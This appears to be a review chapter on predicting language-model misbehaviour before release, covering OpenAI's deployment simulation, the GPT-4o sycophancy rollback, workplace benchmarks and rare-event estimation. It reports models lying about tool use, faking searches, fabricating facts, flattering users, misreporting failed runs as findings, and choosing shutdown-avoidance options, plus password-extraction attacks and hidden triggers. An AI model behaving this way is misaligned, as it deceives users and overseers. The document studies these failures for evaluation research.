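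Demand ratings are also unlikely to capture the effects of wording. "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" require the same arithmetic and should get almost the same ratings. The predictor would therefore give them almost the same chance of success, even for a model that gets only one right.

These predictors estimate whether an answer will be correct. The researchers chose questions with objective answers and left out tasks that require long pieces of writing. Refusals depend on more than ability, since a model may refuse a harmful request even when it is able to answer it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety and fairness, but none of the 18 scales they tested measures either.

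## Does testing on typical inputs forecast behaviour in real use?

For many purposes, a developer deciding whether to release a model only needs to know how often it will misbehave across all the conversations people have with it, which is the behaviour rate r over D_use. A random sample of those conversations would give a good estimate of r, but they haven't happened yet. The nearest substitute is a sample of conversations people have had with the previous model.

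### Typical and adversarial prompts

A typical prompt is drawn at random from D_use or a distribution close to it. Many safety tests instead use adversarial prompts, which testers choose because they are likely to make a model fail.

Adversarial prompts are good for finding out whether anyone can make a model misbehave, and how badly. Testers also need far fewer of them. If 11 in 100,000 replies show a behaviour, a tester needs about 9,000 typical prompts to see it once on average, while a well-chosen adversarial set might bring it out in one reply in ten. For the most serious harms, such as help with building a weapon, a developer can't rely on a random sample to include the right request.

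An adversarial test doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on 10% of hard prompts and 0.01% of all others, and one prompt in 10,000 is hard. In 100,000 prompts, the hard ones cause about one failure and the others about ten. Halving the failure rate on hard prompts would cut the total only from 11 to 10.5.

OpenAI's figures for two of its models show a similar gap. The company keeps a set of challenging prompts, real requests that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, while GPT-5.4 gave none. In ChatGPT, the rate of such answers fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

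### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested a method they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
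4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how many replies show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model or what would happen next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

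The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 was only the starting point, which left three releases to forecast. A grader model checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

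The sample left out a lot of real use. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, and other companies' software built on OpenAI's models. They applied the same filter when they checked the forecasts, so a good match provides no evidence about the excluded conversations. People may well use temporary chats for their more sensitive requests.

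Williams and colleagues analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but they registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases across nine kinds of forbidden content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

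Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model and so couldn't indicate a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Counting small changes as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation looks better in each comparison, but the number of cases is small.

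Forecasting the actual rates is harder. The table shows five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. In confirmation hacking, the model asks the user needless questions instead of doing the task. In calculator hacking, it uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
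|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast. The forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right, but the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a decrease when the rate rose.

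Across all three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even a forecast that gets only those large differences roughly right will have a high correlation. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have given about 0.87.

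The main test that Williams and colleagues had registered was whether the simulation would beat this assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed count:

loss = −(K·ln r + (N − K)·ln(1 − r)) / N

Here r is the forecast rate, and K is the number of replies out of N that showed the behaviour. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and a statistical test found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66, with a threshold of 0.05). A few common behaviours had a large effect on the result. The simulation did better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts by almost the same amount, and its poorer forecast for calculator hacking then made its average loss the higher of the two.

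The simulation predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so they can't pick the better method for each category.

The simulation did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). That only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results. The forecasts they registered before the release didn't meet the threshold against either alternative.

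The same grader measured both the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast can match the observed rate even if the grader misses many cases.

The evidence that the audit can find new misbehaviour comes from a single case. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. They found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release, but the behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it.

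### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because people's conversations changed after the release, or because the simulation ran the model differently from ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in real GPT-5.4 conversations after its release. These inputs came from the right distribution, so any large difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the test environment. They measured the effect of changed inputs by comparing these simulated rates with those based on GPT-5.2 conversations.

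In the categories with the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software in the live product, which they have since fixed.

Changed inputs probably mattered less because the releases were only months apart and people used the same product for similar purposes. Williams and colleagues warn that changed inputs may matter more when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Misbehaviour rates for a single model typically varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations might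 make the best sample.

The test environment also helps explain why the simulation predicted directions better than rates. The simulation underestimated harassment for both models, giving 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rate was 63.4. An error that affects both simulated rates equally cancels out when they are compared to predict a direction, but it remains in full when predicting either rate.

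Tools are a harder problem than the software. When a model searches the web or edits a file, its next step depends on the result, and the website or file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

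The researchers checked how realistic the results were by showing another model one real and one simulated continuation and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, when guessing would give about 50%. When the researchers reran the model that had produced the original sessions, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not report whether their forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, came true.

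Because outsiders can't normally see a company's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another comparison, OpenAI found that 95% of estimates from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such estimates to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to detect that a problem's rate had doubled.

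OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its safety reviews. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. That role seems right, since the method measures how often ordinary use goes wrong and gives little information about what a determined attacker could do.

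### The GPT-4o update

Even a perfect sample of inputs reveals only the problems that somebody looks for in the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

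According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update on a small number of real users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in normal use. The inputs in such a test are about as typical as they can be. But OpenAI measured how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers they preferred and how much they used the product, and by those measures they seemed to like the new version. The company's standard tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

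The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If people tend to click thumbs up when a model agrees with them, training on those clicks makes the model more agreeable, and its score will rise on a test that counts the same clicks.

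Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, and finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the company began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over behaviour problems even on qualitative evidence alone. Deployment simulation might have helped, because the audit in step 3 looks for problems nobody has listed. A developer can also keep the simulated replies and grade them again when someone thinks of a new problem. But an audit would catch sycophancy only if it counted agreeable answers as a fault, and the users in the A/B test mostly seem to have liked them. The 20 categories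 in the later study include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy in general.

### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark questions aren't typical inputs either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for them. They instead tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on the work of their own research group, Epoch AI, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

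The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for a human employee that the model's work met. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

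However, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the next round of tests, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. These two newer models are nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so someone choosing between them by the index would have expected them to be about equally useful. None of the six models in the round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

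Part of the explanation may be that a single index hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. Benchmarks may also miss skills that matter at work, such as judging which results are important. Models did worst on Epoch's open-ended tasks. Some also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

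Epoch's tasks aren't a random sample of its work. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out work that models can already do makes the scores lower than they would be across all the work Epoch's staff do in a week. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results can also change an average by several points.

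Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. For another test, APEX-Agents, the designers used language models to make the tasks harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that this may have made the tasks less like actual work.

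Scores also depend on how good the work has to be to count as a success. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and passes an AI's work only if human judges find it at least as good as a paid professional's, so a model could meet most of a client's requirements on every project and still score zero. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best AI agent when the test came out.

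A company can use the idea behind deployment simulation to estimate how well a new model will do on the company's own work. It can give the model a random sample of jobs the company has already finished and grade the results as it would an employee's. The sample would need to include easy and routine jobs as well as interesting ones, and the company would need to repeat the test when its work changes.

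## How can behaviour too rare to show up in a test be estimated?

Counting failures in a random sample of conversations can measure only behaviours common enough to appear in the sample. Rarer behaviours can still matter when a model is used heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a rate of one in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test on 10,000 random messages would have a 99% chance of missing it.

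Researchers have tried to estimate rates below the rule-of-three bound by extrapolating from near misses, by sampling from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, and by using the network's activations and parameters.

### The same query, 10,000 times

A query that gets a safe answer once may still have an elicitation probability q(x) above zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five small safety-trained models, using 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark without any jailbreaks. For each query, they collected one answer by always picking the most probable token, then 10,000 answers by picking tokens at random in the usual way. An automated grader marked the answers.

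| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one attempt | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would get at least one flag even if the model never misbehaved. But the grader flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, so if its error rate was the same for every model, errors could account for at most a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

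Most people ask a question once, so they are unlikely to get a bad answer that appears once in 10,000 responses. But an attacker can keep asking, and small probabilities also add up across users. If a million people each send a query for which q(x), the probability of a harmful answer, is one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets such an answer.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

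A query with a 0.1% chance of getting an unsafe answer usually looks the same in an ordinary test as one with no chance, because both get a safe answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures this probability, q(x), for each test query and uses the highest values to forecast how high q(x) will go among many more queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

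The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each q(x) into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q(x))

The score rises as q(x) rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then near the top of a Gumbel distribution the logarithm of S is roughly a straight line:

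ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the highest score should be close to the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln q(x) for the riskiest query by the same fraction. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems had the same form, but used compute instead of the number of queries.

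Here is an invented example in which that fraction is two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Highest q(x) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A test that collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly not show the behaviour. The riskiest of a million queries is forecast to produce it about once in 15 attempts.

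To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest q(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To reduce computation, they counted only one particular harmful text as the behaviour, because they could calculate its probability without sampling any answers.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and the simpler method's was 2.4, or a factor of about 250. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was still a factor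 of about 50, the others must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

The probability of one fixed text is a poor measure of harmful help, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, which amounted to 17 percentage points because the probabilities were higher. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its answers.

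They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned option the more likely choice. In those cases, the error was 14 points for their method and 18 for the bell curve.

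### When the forecast is too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, finds that these forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer direction, but too low when the test set misses a rare kind of failure that occurs in use.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the upward bias to how the method estimates the rarity of each score. It puts the chance that a query exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores at one in 1,001. On the logarithmic scale used in the fit, the true chance averages closer to one in 1,800. The error is smaller for the other scores, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. The tail may also be curved rather than straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

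Errors can be much larger when the test set lacks a whole kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum gave a model a password and told it never to reveal it. Most of their prompts were moderately clever attempts to get the password, but 0.32% were attacks optimised by computer against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the test set therefore usually took no account of the attacks that mattered most.

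They designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. Using WildChat messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries about a given substance in the same way, so their test sets were probably less likely than a sample of real users' messages to miss a rare kind of query.

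A better formula can't help much if common queries carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But they tested it only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so there is no evidence that it works for failures of a kind nobody has found.

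### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues collect answers from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often. They give each answer y a weight:

w(y) = p(y) / p′(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives this answer, and p′(y) is the probability that the altered model does. A computer can calculate each by multiplying the probabilities that model assigns to the answer's tokens. The researchers estimate q(x) by adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by the total number of answers.

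Suppose q(x) is 0.0001. A tester who collects 500 answers from the original model can expect 0.05 harmful ones and has a 95% chance of seeing none. If the altered model misbehaves 10% of the time, 500 answers will contain about 50 harmful ones. In the simplest case, the alteration makes every harmful answer exactly 1,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. To get an equally precise estimate from the original model, the tester would need more than 500,000 answers.

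The saving in practice was much smaller. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. A real alteration makes some harmful answers far more likely and others only slightly more likely, so the samples' weights vary and a few large ones can dominate the total.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain answers per query. If q(x) is 0.0001, a sample of that size contains one harmful answer on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. They left out the queries whose samples contained none, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rarest behaviour.

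Estimates that take less computation also made it possible to measure how much wording matters. Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each query, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, the riskiest rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate of q(x) for one query can therefore be a poor guide to q(x) for another, even one with the same meaning.

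A tester can still use many such estimates to predict risk on new queries. If F is the share of queries whose q(x) is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a q(x) above it is 1 − Fⁿ, the same calculation as for repeated attempts at a task. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries and predicted the risk on the other 70% well. But they split the queries at random, so nearly every new query had other rewordings of the same request in the 30%. The risk on unfamiliar requests would be harder to predict.

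### Failures that take several forms

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage.

Suppose a model can give a harmful answer in two ways, A and B, each with probability 0.00005. The altered model produces A 10% of the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. In 500 answers, a tester will see about 50 As and almost certainly no Bs, and will estimate q(x) at 0.00005, half the true value. About one test in 200 will include a B. Its weight is 5, so it adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is then about 100 times the true value. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average, but a tester who runs only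 one test will probably get an estimate that is too low and have no sign that anything is missing.

Yang and colleagues designed a method to reduce this problem and tested it on more than 300 rare events, some as unlikely as one in a billion. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the setting where results were easiest to verify, even when preparing the altered model was counted. For events this rare, 95% of repeated estimates with GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The researchers used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the results took a huge number of samples.

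In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested a method from Dorman and Gillman's *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). The method explores possible answers by making small changes to earlier ones, and it found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small changes, which make it hard to reach a harmful answer that is very different from the ones already found.

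Testers can also estimate rare behaviour without reweighting. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri measured how often a series of less safe versions of Qwen 3 4B complied with harmful requests. On a logarithmic scale, the rate fell in roughly a straight line as the versions became more like the original model, so Pernice and Aranguri extended the line to estimate the original's rate. They needed up to 30 times fewer answers than with plain sampling to separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it always refused. This tested how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

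Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked whether fine-tuning a model to write secure code had made insecure code rarer. In their main example, 2,000 answers from each version usually contained no failures, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had worked. Using up to about 1,000 graded answers, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. They checked their 41 estimates against direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three.

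Reichherzer and colleagues compared reweighting with extending a trend. Reweighting was more accurate when the model had to complete a single expression and could fail in only one way. When the model had to write a whole function, failures took several forms and reweighting sometimes gave estimates that were far off, as we would expect from under-coverage. Extending the trend avoided those large errors.

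Liu and colleagues have the original model, rather than an altered one, write many answers at once and pause at several points. The model's activations give some indication of which unfinished answers are likely to end badly, so the researchers copy those and drop some of the rest. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.01, so the two have a combined weight of 0.02. If the researchers replace them with 50 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of the copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

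The estimate is unbiased even when the activations predict the outcome poorly. Poor predictions make it less efficient, because the extra copies are then made of answers that end harmlessly. Since every token comes from the original model, testers can also reuse the answers if they later change their definition of harm.

### Estimating from the model's internals

All these methods need examples of the behaviour, even if the examples come from another model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need no examples. They call the problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by sampling.

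They studied a very simple case. The model always outputs its most probable next token, and the behaviour is outputting one particular token, such as a certain word. Only the input is random, so q(x) is 0 or 1 and the quantity to estimate is the behaviour rate r. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, for example random English words or fragments of code.

Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and chose target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. They compared four methods:

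- Two used importance sampling on inputs. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then reweighted the results.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition split the model's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined each part with its counterparts from all the other inputs, as if the two were independent, and counted how many of the resulting combinations would produce the target token. From 65,536 inputs, this gives over 4 billion combinations.
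- Gaussian Logit Difference fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and used the curve to estimate how often the gap would close.

Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because searching for an example of a rare behaviour can be impossible. They imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but anyone can easily estimate the string's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

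The experiment is far simpler than any real safety problem because it is restricted to one token. ARC, the research organisation where Wu and Hilton did this work, points out that a developer could filter out a forbidden token. The behaviours that worry people usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports problems with both kinds of method. Searching for inputs often finds none that produce the rarest tokens, so it gives an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, because it treats parts of an activation as independent when they may only be uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know for a real model.

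Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of activations pass one threshold, 10% of those pass a higher one, and so on for seven stages, the final probability is one in 10 million, although passing any single stage is not rare. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the older Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

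*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks approximately how likely the different values of each number in the network are, whereas formal verification tracks the range of values each number can take. With the same amount of computation, its squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

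This is a narrow exception to the claim that behaviour can only be characterised by sampling. Wu and colleagues used untrained networks with random parameters and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their theory relies on the parameters being random, but training gives a language model's parameters a complicated structure. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type, either.

### Assumptions about unseen failures

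Each method assumes that unseen failures resemble sampled or modelled behaviour. Jones and colleagues' forecast works if the riskiest future queries fall on the line fitted to the test queries. Importance sampling works if the altered model fails in all the important ways the original does. Wu and Hilton's internal methods work if activations in rare cases follow the pattern fitted to activations in ordinary cases.

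Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly by brute force, so most of the evidence comes from small models or fairly modest numbers of queries. Jones and colleagues' largest forecasts of the riskiest query covered 90,000 queries, or about three seconds of ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

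When a behaviour is rare, a grader's false alarms can also outnumber the real cases, which makes the estimate far too high. Importance sampling needs far fewer answers in total, so it is more practical for people to check the flagged ones.

None of these methods can make up for a test distribution that leaves out the inputs that cause the failure, such as a trigger phrase no tester knows about.

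## What happens when use differs from the test, or the model recognises the test?

A developer can run a large test, grade every answer correctly and still misjudge a model, because people will use it on a different mixture of inputs. The invented model got 3% of test sums wrong but 13.5% of users' sums wrong, and the gap can be far wider if a model misbehaves only on inputs that are rare in the test and common in use.

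### A trigger that the test rarely hits

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calls such an input a trigger. For example, a self-driving car's makers may test it on very few snowy roads, and someone who drives only where it snows may buy it. Developers may also test a language model on hardly any toxic messages, though some of its users write little else.

Srivastava works out how wrong a tester can be about such a model. Let e be the chance that an input drawn from D_test is a trigger, and d the chance that an input drawn from D_use is one. Loss here means a score for how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 1, and L is the amount by which a trigger raises it. The tester draws m inputs at random from D_test, sees only the model's answers, and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the expected error is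 at least this large:

error ≥ (dL/4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose 1 in 10,000 test inputs is a trigger (e = 0.0001), 1 in 5 real inputs is a trigger (d = 0.2), and the model always misbehaves on triggers and never otherwise (L = 1). After 1,000 tests, the minimum error is 0.05 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.045, so the tester's estimate of the misbehaviour rate can be off by an average of at least 4.5 percentage points.

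If the behaviour appears in none of 1,000 test prompts, the rule of three puts its rate over D_test below 0.3%. That bound is correct, since the true rate over D_test is 0.01%, but it does not show that the rate over D_use is 20%.

The proof compares a safe model with one that gives exactly the same answers except on triggers, where it misbehaves. A test of 1,000 random inputs misses every trigger about 90% of the time. When it does, the tester has the same record for both models and must give both the same estimate. The true rates are 0% and 20%, so any shared estimate is off by at least 10 points for one of them. The formula's 4.5 points is lower mainly because the proof uses a general inequality that understates the error by about half.

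More tests help once there are enough of them to hit a trigger:

| Random tests (m) | Chance of hitting a trigger | Minimum error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.018 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.0025 |

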